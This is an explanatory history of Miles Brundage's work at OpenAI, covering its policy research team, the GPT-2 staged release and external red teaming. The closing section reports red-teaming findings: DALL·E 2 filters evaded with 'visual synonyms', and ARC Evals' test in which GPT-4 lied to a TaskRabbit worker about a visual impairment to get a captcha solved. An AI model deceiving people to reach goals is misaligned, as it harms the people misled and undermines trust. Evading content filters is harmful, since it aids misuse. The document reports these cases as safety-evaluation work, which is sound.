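# Miles Brundage and OpenAI's policy research team, from 2018 to AGI Readiness

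## How did Miles Brundage come to join OpenAI in 2018?

Miles Brundage is an artificial intelligence (AI) policy researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2018 until October 2024. His website lists three successive jobs there: Research Scientist on the Policy team, Head of Policy Research, and Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the last two jobs, he led a group that studied how the company's systems would affect society and advised on how to respond. According to the Center for a New American Security's profile *Dr. Miles Brundage*, he now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants outside auditors to check the most advanced AI systems.

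### A small laboratory and a young field

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and it still had no commercial products in 2018. OpenAI reported a full-time staff of 60 researchers and engineers on an early mission page, and around 100 employees in March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). Its best-known work at the time was a system that played the video game Dota 2.

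OpenAI was unusual in its stated aim of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, if possible by building it first. It set this out in a short statement of principles, the Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered on 10 April. Some of the Charter's promises were strange for a technology organisation. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. It also expected to publish less of its research over time, for reasons of safety and security. To carry out such promises, somebody has to decide when another project is close enough to AGI and which results are too risky to publish.

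Such questions belonged to a field that people had only recently begun to call AI policy. In 2017 Brundage wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which later updated it. He defined AI policy there as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI", preferring "societal" to "governmental" because many people outside government make such decisions too. He split the field into short-term issues, such as liability for driverless cars and biased algorithms, and long-term ones, such as accidents with far more capable systems or the instability they might cause between states. By his estimate, less than a tenth of the work dealt with highly capable future systems. The field was so small that people in it kept meeting each other. His "nearly comprehensive" list of places doing serious long-term research has eight entries, one of them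 OpenAI.

### From energy policy to Oxford

Brundage began his career in energy. After a political science degree at George Washington University, he spent two years at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for speculative energy research. ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence* (2017) dates his interest in AI to about 2012, while he was still working in Washington. A friend steered him towards Arizona State University, where he entered a doctoral programme in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology. He studied solar power and biofuels there for a while and took a few AI classes on the side, but at first he did not know what to do with AI.

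Brundage's own later account sounds more certain. In his October 2024 farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that about twelve years earlier he had resolved to devote his life to something close to OpenAI's mission, and that he stayed up all night writing down his thoughts when its founders announced the laboratory. The 2017 profile gives the same date and has the advantage of being closer to the events.

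By 2016 Brundage was publishing on AI policy with Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who also sat on his dissertation committee. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) described AI as something people already used every day, in search engines and phones. David Guston, who chaired the committee, specialized in responsible research and innovation, an approach in which scientists consider the social consequences of their work while they are doing it. *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019) applied this approach to AI. Brundage argued, roughly, that nobody can list AI's uses in advance because it is a general purpose technology, like electricity or writing, and that software spreads almost instantly once it is public. He concluded that the decision to publish matters more in AI than in most fields, and that developers need shared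 norms for making it.

The dissertation also has a chapter of formal models, one of which uses game theory to describe the "AI arms race". If the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so somebody has to change the incentives. If it is a Stag Hunt, each side would rather cooperate provided it trusts the other to do the same, so reassurance may be enough. Brundage's committee approved the dissertation in April 2018, but he didn't receive the degree until December 2019, and the final text discusses events from 2019, including some he took part in at OpenAI. It is therefore imperfect evidence of what he thought before he was hired.

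The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) offered Brundage a fellowship just after he defended his dissertation proposal, and he worked there from 2016 to 2018 while finishing the doctorate. FHI was a research institute at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to draw attention to the risks of advanced AI. The university closed FHI in 2024. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a partner institute in Cambridge, describes his work at FHI as developing rigorous methods for analysing how AI might develop and what policies would suit each case. Much of this work consisted of workshops where he brought together academics from the United States, Europe and China, companies such as Google, and campaigners such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation to think through possible futures.

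The best record of his views in this period is a June 2017 interview, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). In it, he discussed what he called bad actors. He said the spread of AI tools would raise the floor of the skill level, letting people with little money or training do things that once took experts. He was unsure whom to worry about most, because states and large companies have the most resources but, at least in democracies, are accountable to someone, unlike a lone individual.

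The other subject was racing. If several companies or countries are competing to build the most capable system, and safety measures slow a developer down, each has a reason to skimp on safety because taking the trouble may lose it the lead. Brundage pointed to a mathematical model of this by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at FHI, though he thought it too stark and dependent on its assumptions. He wanted arrangements that developers would find it in their own interest to join, such as a pact that gives a developer access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if it accepts safety monitoring. He said twice that he had not worked the idea out. He was also wary of governments taking charge, because that might intensify the race he hoped to avoid.

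Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, then asked what a policy researcher could usefully do inside a laboratory such as OpenAI or Google's DeepMind. Brundage said that people there did much the same work as he did at a university, but they saw AI development directly, so they could learn what problems existing systems were having. He added that laboratory staff had done a lot to draw attention to safety. When Wiblin worried about ending up somewhere irrelevant, Brundage replied that one did not have to be where the newest systems were, and that governments still framed the debate. Asked for a vacancy he wished someone would fill, he named one at DeepMind. The interview helps explain why he would take a laboratory job, but nothing in it indicates that he had OpenAI in mind.

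### The report on malicious use

By then he was already working with OpenAI staff. On 19 and 20 February 2017, he and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The workshop led to a report a year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which describes the process in an appendix. The first day began with talks on computer security, AI and robotics, after which the participants split into groups to imagine attacks and then defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and to other experts.

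The report is organised expert judgement and describes itself as exploratory. It covers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

The other guests at the Oxford workshop Brundage attended included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei from OpenAI, and Amanda Askell and Michael Page, who were both then at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Page had moved to OpenAI by the time the report appeared, and Askell was working there by early 2019. Two years after the workshop, Clark, Askell and Brundage would speak together for OpenAI's policy work.

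Cussins (2018) noted in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* that the finished report ran to 100 pages and had 26 authors from 14 institutions. Three of them, Clark, Page and Amodei, gave OpenAI as their affiliation. The names are listed in order of contribution, with Clark third, after Brundage and Avin, Page twenty-third and Amodei last, so Clark probably did most of OpenAI's part of the writing.

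Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper by replacing human labour. Software could, for example, write thousands of fraudulent messages, each tailored to one victim. They also expected AI to make new attacks possible, including attacks on AI systems themselves, and to make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Their examples covered digital, physical and political security, and included a hacked cleaning robot that carries a bomb to its target and a state that uses automated surveillance to arrest people before they have done anything.

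They made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that their work can be used for harm as well as good, and warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful use. The field should borrow good practices from older disciplines with the same problem, above all computer security, where "red teams" of experts attack a system to find its weak points. Finally, many more kinds of people should join the discussion.

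The report included the idea most relevant to Brundage's later work, weighing the risks of research before publishing it, as a question for further study rather than as one of its four recommendations. The question was whether some results should go through a risk assessment to decide how openly to share them, as happens in biotechnology, or whether that would be premature. The report also raised the possibility of a central provider that lets customers use a system without giving them its technical details, and of sharing sensitive results only within a trusted group. It stressed the benefits of openness and warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial.

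In OpenAI's post *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (20 February 2018), Clark, Page and Amodei listed pre-publication risk assessments among the "potential solutions". Clark also took the report to Washington. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he told a House subcommittee on 18 April that ordinary controls did not seem to fit a technology made of software that runs on standard hardware. He argued that developers would have to change their own norms and learn to look at their work as an attacker would.

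The report may have helped Brundage get the job, but this is an inference. It shows that he and OpenAI had a working relationship, which OpenAI described in a post as almost a year of sustained work with FHI and other partners. The same post ends by saying that OpenAI was "especially keen to work with more researchers" who wanted to contribute to policy debates, a description that fitted Brundage well. In summaries of his career, he gives the position and the year but does not explain how the offer came about.

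### The hire and the team he joined

Brundage seems to have joined OpenAI between the spring and autumn of 2018, a range of about six months. In Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), released on 25 April, the host introduced him as a fellow at FHI. In a podcast released on 6 November, the journalist Craig Smith (2018) described him as working on OpenAI's policy team, but said he had still been at FHI when they spoke. Fortune (2024) reported that he would leave OpenAI on 25 October 2024 after more than six years, so he must have started before late October 2018. The spring limit is less certain, because podcasts often come out weeks after they are recorded, as Smith's did.

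The policy team, or at least its name, was new. Clark, a former journalist, still gave his title as Strategy and Communications Director in his April testimony. By February 2019 he was Policy Director, which suggests that OpenAI was making policy a separate function at about the time it hired Brundage. In March 2019 OpenAI said its staff worked in three main areas, capabilities, safety and policy, but it did not say how many of its roughly 100 people worked on policy. Brundage's title was Research Scientist, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell* page lists Askell as a research scientist in ethics and policy.

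All three explained their work in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview from the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Brundage took back part of what he had written two years earlier, calling the distinction between short-term and long-term AI policy "super overblown" and admitting that he had helped to spread it. He said that both would involve the same companies and governments, and perhaps the same policies, and that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual progress rather than a sudden leap.

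Clark said that Brundage and Askell produced "a lot of fundamental ideas", while he acted as a translator, spending perhaps half his time explaining those ideas, and technical trends in general, to policymakers. The two researchers also talked to officials now and then. Clark meant this as an alternative to the usual arrangement, in which a company sends a lobbyist or former politician to the capital and keeps the people who understand the technology at head office. He said the usual arrangement leaves both sides less informed than they could be. He had found that officials thought four or five years ahead but rarely met anyone who could give them a coherent technical account of what was coming.

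## What was policy research for, and whom did it answer to?

Cullen O'Keefe joined Clark's Policy team in August 2019, three months after finishing Harvard Law School. The following January, he took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible. When someone asked about his job, O'Keefe (2020), in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, sorted the team's work into three kinds: internal advocacy for whatever would help OpenAI meet its policy goals, research on AI policy for outside readers, and public and private advocacy to governments and industry.

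O'Keefe spent most of his own time on the first two. He read academic literature, drafted papers, collected comments, and met colleagues from other parts of the company, which he especially liked because it made the results technically well informed. When another reader asked what he would tell the US President about AI safety, he said he had not thought about it much because he was concentrating on research and on other companies, but he suggested antitrust leniency for companies that cooperate on safety. He was speaking for himself, over a weekend, five months into the job, so this is a new employee's description of the work and not an official mandate, but it is still a useful baseline. Internal advocacy in particular is something a university researcher can hardly do.

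### From Clark to Brundage

OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon afterwards launched its first commercial product, an interface (API) that let customers use its models. On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving, and that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

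OpenAI did not name the colleagues who were leaving. Commenters on a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, pieced together a list from Twitter and LinkedIn. Clark had announced he was leaving, and Askell's profile showed her leaving in February 2021. Both went to Anthropic, the rival laboratory that Clark and Amodei helped found. Of the three people who had explained OpenAI's policy work in the February 2019 interview, only Brundage remained.

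It is uncertain when Brundage became Head of Policy Research, and his website does not give the date. Gradient Dissent's *Societal Impacts of AI with Miles Brundage* (2020) still introduced him as a Research Scientist on the Policy team on 30 June 2020. He was Head of Policy Research by 2 August 2022, in SuperDataScience's *SDS 597* (2022). Between those dates, Clark's exit left the Policy team without its director, but neither programme links his exit to Brundage's promotion.

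Brundage took over only part of Clark's old job. In an interview with SuperDataScience, he called policy research "an internal think tank of some sort" and said OpenAI also had a public policy team, which talked to governments. By then, OpenAI had ended the arrangement Clark defended in 2019, in which researchers and government contacts were on one team.

Brundage said the think tank's job was to work out how people might misuse OpenAI's models, or come to harm through them by accident, and how to prevent it. The evidence informed the company's rules for its products and its conversations with governments. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI at first let people upload a picture of themselves and alter it, but then decided this was one of the riskier features, because a user could upload a picture of someone else and put that person in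 a humiliating scene. By August 2022 users could make realistic images of imaginary people but not of real ones. Brundage said his team was heavily involved in studying such issues, but he didn't say who made the decision.

Husanjot Chahal, a researcher in the group, gave a similar account in October 2023. Chahal said the group tried to understand OpenAI's current and potential impact on the world and to recommend the best policies for dealing with advanced AI. The work was meant to inform both OpenAI and important people and organisations outside it.

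Chahal's description includes two of the three kinds of work on O'Keefe's list, but not advocacy to governments. The team still had contact with outsiders. Chahal was interviewing officials in several countries, and Brundage described how OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, had read each other's rules on misuse and eventually published a joint set of best practices. But the job of representing OpenAI to governments had moved elsewhere. Chahal also described the internal work as "informing", where O'Keefe had called it "advocacy". Someone who informs may leave the decision to others instead of pressing for a particular one. But Chahal was introducing a project to a stranger, and I would not put much weight on one word if it were the only evidence of a change.

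### The sub-teams and Global Affairs

Chahal worked on a geopolitics team within policy research. Brundage mentioned another sub-team, economic research, in his farewell post. This is consistent with *Miles Brundage*, a profile by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), which lists the economic impacts of AI and international cooperation among the subjects on which he advised other researchers. According to IFP, he also managed the team that developed OpenAI's programme of red teaming by outside experts. It is unclear whether that team was a standing unit with its own head.

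Dealing with governments became the work of a separate department, Global Affairs. According to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*, which relays a Financial Times report of 13 June 2024, the department had three people at the start of 2023, had 35 by the time of the report, and planned to have 50 by the end of 2024. David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, recalled that only three people were handling public policy when ChatGPT already had 100 million users. He said "there was nobody who could pick up the phone" when senior officials asked for a conversation.

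The public policy team that Brundage mentioned in 2022 was probably no more than a few people, and the larger department that followed was largely a response to ChatGPT. Anna Makanju, vice president of government affairs, spoke for the department in the Financial Times report. Chan Park came from Microsoft in November 2023 to lead policy and partnerships in the United States and Canada. Chris Lehane, who had worked for the Clinton administration and Airbnb, joined in April 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024). OpenAI reported spending $340,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of that year, 30% more than before. The operation was still small by industry standards, while Meta spent $7.6 million in the same quarter.

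Computing reported that during the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI argued that some of its models should not count as "high risk", a label that brings stricter rules. It also opposed giving regulators access to pre-training data, the huge collections of text from which a model first learns, arguing that the data used for later fine-tuning are a better guide to risk. The Act went against OpenAI on both points, at least in part. Makanju said the company was not trying to "quash regulations", because its goal was AGI that benefits everyone, not maximum profit.

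Some people in the industry complained that OpenAI was replacing specialists in AI policy with ordinary technology lobbyists. This was close to the arrangement Clark had criticised in 2019. Global Affairs, the "policy team" in Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), has kept growing since. In September 2026, the article reported three more hires, all for policy in the American states. One of them, Jessica Schumer, had been chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and had most recently worked for Amazon.

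### Three conversations with Taiwan

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, published transcripts of meetings with visitors, including three in 2023 with people from OpenAI. The three transcripts give an unusually direct view of how the company's policy functions differed. Participants could edit them before publication, so they contain only what OpenAI's staff were content to make public.

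The earliest, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI*, dates from the spring, after GPT-4's release and before public assemblies that Tang was planning for June. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his colleague Arka Dhar wanted to know how far the public could settle questions of AI policy. They asked mostly about Polis, an online tool where people vote on each other's short statements. It groups participants by how they vote and identifies the statements that people in every group support. Tang explained that Polis maps differences of opinion, so ten thousand people who vote the same way appear as a single point and cannot drown out a minority.

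Dhar had already tried Polis with OpenAI staff and some paid outsiders, and Zaremba said they would try to build a prototype. Neither Zaremba nor Dhar mentioned the policy research team. Tang later said the conversation eventually led to OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which paid outside teams to experiment with public input on how AI should behave.

James Hairston, OpenAI's head of international policy, met Tang in mid-October, just after a United Nations forum on internet governance in Kyoto. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI*, he said he had been at the company for about five months. He asked about the ministry's priorities, the coming Asia-Pacific summit and Taiwan's plans for computing hardware, and offered help several times. Tang asked why OpenAI's models were so bad at Taiwanese and why the company had not released smaller models that anyone could download.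 Hairston said OpenAI was still working out the right techniques for languages, and offered to put Tang's staff in touch with its researchers. He promised to come back with an answer about the smaller models. This was ordinary diplomacy, in which he built a relationship and took care not to commit the company to anything.

Chahal's interview took place later that month, before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, Chahal described a study of which AI risks governments worry about, how much, and how urgently. It covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Netherlands, chosen for their current or potential importance in the supply of computer chips. The geopolitics team first read strategy papers and regulations, but these varied so much in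 how far they discussed risk that comparing them would have required too many assumptions. The team therefore decided to ask officials in every country the same questions.

Tang had already filled in the questionnaire, and Chahal followed up on the answers. Chahal asked whether AI development should speed up, slow down or pause, and whether managing the risks would eventually take a new international body. Chahal also asked whether officials talked about AGI in private, since only the British government, of the seven, had discussed long-term existential risks in its policy documents. Chahal was trying to find out where governments agreed and disagreed, as groundwork for cooperation between them. Hairston wanted Taiwan to have a good relationship with OpenAI, whereas Chahal wanted accurate answers and asked for the names of other people to interview.

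This division was hard to see from outside OpenAI. Tang, a minister, asked Hairston whether "Husan" was also on his team, and the published transcript has no direct answer.

### Who was Brundage's manager?

The links below Brundage are fairly clear. He led Policy Research, and the geopolitics team belonged to it. The link above him is missing.

Mira Murati is the most obvious candidate to have overseen Policy Research, although OpenAI did not place the team under her in the announcements about her roles. In December 2020, it put her in charge of research, product and partnerships. About 18 months later it made her chief technology officer, which it presented as a reflection of her leadership in those areas. When the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and named her interim replacement, OpenAI said that she already led the research, product and safety functions and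 had experience in AI governance and policy. Policy Research studied the effects of new models, so it could have belonged under any of these areas, but her experience in policy does not show that she managed the team.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of Brundage's group, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she described the group's task in 2024 as thinking about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, with particular concern about a few companies holding too much of the world's AI capability. The newspaper's account does not name the group's manager. A research team's independence depends a lot on who can overrule it, but it is also unclear how Global Affairs and Policy Research settled disagreements, or which executive would have settled them if the two teams could not.

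### Should a company do this research itself?

The main argument for doing policy research inside an AI lab is access. O'Keefe's papers benefited from conversations with the engineers, and Brundage's team could see how customers were using a model and use what it learned to shape the rules. An outside researcher usually has to wait until after the release to raise objections. Brundage had made much the same point about people in laboratories in 2017, when he was still at Oxford.

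The argument against in-house policy research is that the company has a stake in the answers. If someone in Policy Research had concluded that regulators do need to see pre-training data, publishing that would have given OpenAI's opponents in Brussels an argument against its own lobbyists. This can affect research even if nobody suppresses anything, because researchers can see which topics will cause trouble. Brundage came to hold a version of this view. When he left, he complained of growing limits on what he could publish, and McKay quotes his wish to influence AI "from outside the industry rather than inside" in *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*.

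Chahal's study is a harder case. Chahal expected that it might never be published openly, because of confidentiality clauses and the coordination it required with officials. An independent institute might well have had to accept the same terms, but it would not also have had a department whose job was to influence some of the same governments. Chahal said that the results would go to the participants, selected researchers and unspecified people inside OpenAI. Brundage had said the year before that his team's evidence informed the company's talks with governments, so it would be no surprise if Global Affairs saw the results, though there is no evidence that it did.

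As one remedy, Tang had suggested to Zaremba in the spring that an organisation people regard as neutral should run consultations on contentious questions, and that OpenAI should promise in advance to respond to the results. Tang gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, which could also invite OpenAI's competitors. Zaremba accepted that the moderators might have to come from outside the company.

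An outside body is better suited to some of the team's tasks than to others. It can survey governments or study the economy, perhaps with more credibility than OpenAI, but it can't easily join a meeting about an unreleased model and argue for a delay. The argument for an in-house team is therefore strongest for the internal advocacy that O'Keefe put first on his list, and weakest for published work on how governments should regulate the company. OpenAI wanted the same people to do both. In December 2020 Murati had promised that it would keep publishing research on AI's impact "independent of our immediate product goals", but she did not say who would decide whether a paper met that standard.

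## What did the policy research team produce?

The team's best-documented work dates from before Brundage led it. In early 2019, OpenAI had to decide what to do with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text, and the Policy team helped turn that decision into a nine-month experiment in releasing a model in stages. Later, the team's main products were tests of new models by outside experts, public reports of the results, and research papers.

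### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and built it in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted as a model trains. When given an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story and added a biologist named Jorge Pérez. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

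Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, reconstructs the decision from interviews with OpenAI staff, who are given invented names. A senior employee called Cameron recalled that people tried the model during 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. A month or two later, Cameron used it to generate false news about Theresa May and Brexit and posted the results to colleagues, who became more worried.

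Cameron also gave two reasons that had less to do with GPT-2. One was to start changing the field's publishing habits while the models were still weak, because it would be too late once the matter was serious. The other was to get the public's attention and frame the subject before anyone else did. In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned "realistic, long articles" as a possible use of a related model.

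On 14 February OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and the smallest model. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it did this because it was concerned about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news, impersonation and spam. It admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it could at most gain time. It called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

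### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI announced what it called a staged release, in which it would publish the models in order of size and watch what happened after each step. It would also share the larger models early with selected outside researchers. The last release came on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
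|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Sample outputs from all four models and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) | Technical report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Detection software and a "model card" describing the model's limits and biases |

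OpenAI and its partners measured how convincing the text was, whether software could recognise it, and whether anyone was misusing it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested the first of these on readers. In results OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. The Cornell team later asked people to score text from three of the models for credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

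In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detector for generated text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. A platform with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. In November, OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company concluded that software also needed human judgement and other evidence, such as information about the account that posted the text.

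Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They gave it extra training on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got synthetic propaganda for each ideology. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" in practice. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

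It is hard to tell from the absence of known misuse whether holding back the model was useful, because the model may never have been dangerous. The partners' experiments are better evidence because they tested particular worries directly, but they measured what GPT-2 could do, not what people would do with it.

Staged release also depended on other laboratories. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The start-up Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington cooperated by adopting similar policies for their own models. But by November others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the process partly to give the field a complete test case. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on the release, describes a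 less successful attempt at staged release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

### Brundage's part and the charge of hype

Brundage is listed sixth of seven on the February announcement, after Clark, and first of eight on the May update that introduced staged release. He is also the second author of the technical report. The bylines suggest that he became one of the main people responsible for the policy as it developed, though they do not show who had the idea or made the final decision.

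Many AI researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. The Gradient published an open letter titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release without taking a position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. One researcher joked on Twitter that the model had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, adding, "So it's dangerous now." The joke had a serious point, since AI usually advances in small steps and it is hard to say which one creates a new danger. Other researchers complained that they were well placed to study GPT-2's risks but could not get access to it.

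The harshest accusation, which Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, came from some critics who called the whole thing a publicity stunt. OpenAI had given selected journalists access to a demonstration while denying the full model to most researchers. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse what they released.

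The policy team had given its reasons in the release-day interview with 80,000 Hours. Brundage said that researchers had withheld models and code before, but argued that it was new to do so explicitly because of misuse and to explain it openly so that others could debate it. Askell stressed honesty about the team's intentions. Clark compared OpenAI to a company that builds a lawn mower, knows that it sometimes drips oil, and leads its press campaign with the leak. He thought journalists felt that the harms of AI got too little coverage, and he wanted to give them a way to discuss those harms.

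Clark concedes part of the charge, that he wanted press attention. But Cameron's account of the months before the release suggests that the worry was also real. Both have a reason to defend the decision, though a laboratory can sincerely worry about a model and also welcome the headlines.

### The 2025 dispute

OpenAI returned to the argument six years later, in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practise by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was its approach with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, learns from how people use it, and improves the safeguards for the next one.

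Brundage, who had left by then, objected publicly. According to Nolan, Brundage wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said "none of it" had rested on thinking of AGI as a sudden jump. He was more concerned that OpenAI might use this history to make past caution look foolish. People who raise concerns would then need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

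The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. On the day of the announcement, he told 80,000 Hours that progress looked gradual. In its May update, OpenAI said staged release was meant to let people assess each model before the next came out, which is close to iterative deployment. But "100%" is an overstatement, because in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again, and MIT Technology Review described the May plan as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI was also partly right that the release was practice, since Cameron said the staff were rehearsing for models that would matter more in five years. However, Cameron expected progress to keep speeding up, which is different from expecting a sudden jump.

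OpenAI may have reconsidered its wording. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version of the post that described the caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, which is harsher than "outsized".

A year earlier, Clark, by then at Anthropic, had drawn a different lesson from the same episode. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could now train a model of that class for about $20, and quoted Clark's judgement that people like him had a poor record of predicting the timing and severity of harms. Clark saw this as a reason to be careful about basing policy on imagined future risks, though he still supported the original announcement's request that governments monitor AI's progress and effects. Brundage worried more about waiting for proof that may arrive too late.

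### Outside experts and the first system cards

OpenAI cannot take back a model's parameters once it has published them. The API let it keep its strongest models on its own servers, so it could test them, and change them both before and after release. This made the external red teaming programme that Brundage's team developed much more useful.

In Knowledge Distillation's *Inside OpenAI's trust and safety operation*, Rosie Campbell, who moved from OpenAI's product side to policy research, explained where red teaming fits among the company's safety measures. Staff first filter the training data. They then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, partly so that it refuses dangerous requests, and run standard tests of its abilities. Next, OpenAI red-teams the model by hiring outsiders to do their best to make it behave badly. Campbell said that staff sometimes tried this themselves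 but were not experts in subjects such as disinformation, so they could not be sure they had pushed hard enough. After release, OpenAI uses software to monitor for misuse.

In an early large exercise in 2022, OpenAI recruited outside experts to look for ways to produce harmful pictures with its image generator, DALL·E 2, and get round the filters. One weakness was what the system card called visual synonyms, such as asking for a pool of red liquid when a user could not ask for blood. The card also documented stereotypes, such as pictures of lawyers that mostly showed white men. That July, OpenAI changed the system to show a wider range of people when a request did not specify race or gender. Pamela Mishkin was the card's first author and Brundage the third of five.

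For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk, disinformation and international security. They worked first with early versions that had fewer safeguards. The GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, includes answers from before and after the safety work. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early model offered suggestions and the released model refused. OpenAI used the experts' findings to collect more training data, such as data to make the model better at refusing to explain how to synthesise dangerous chemicals.

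The most famous test came from ARC Evals, an outside organisation now called METR, which examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. As Campbell told it, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a visual impairment. The story shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone to reach a goal, but ARC's preliminary conclusion was that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves.

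Campbell pointed out that such tests are informative but slow and expensive, while multiple-choice questions are cheap but may miss the danger. Her colleagues discussed running the cheap tests often and starting the expensive ones only when a model passed a certain score.

The system cards grew out of this testing. OpenAI had published a model card with the full GPT-2, following a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had proposed for describing a model's uses and limits. A system card also covers the filters, usage rules and monitoring around the model. Brundage wrote that his teams drove "the first several" system cards, and the DALL·E 2 byline supports his account. The cards gave outsiders details they could not have found themselves. But OpenAI chose the experts, decided which problems to fix and wrote the cards, so readers had to trust the company about anything it left out.

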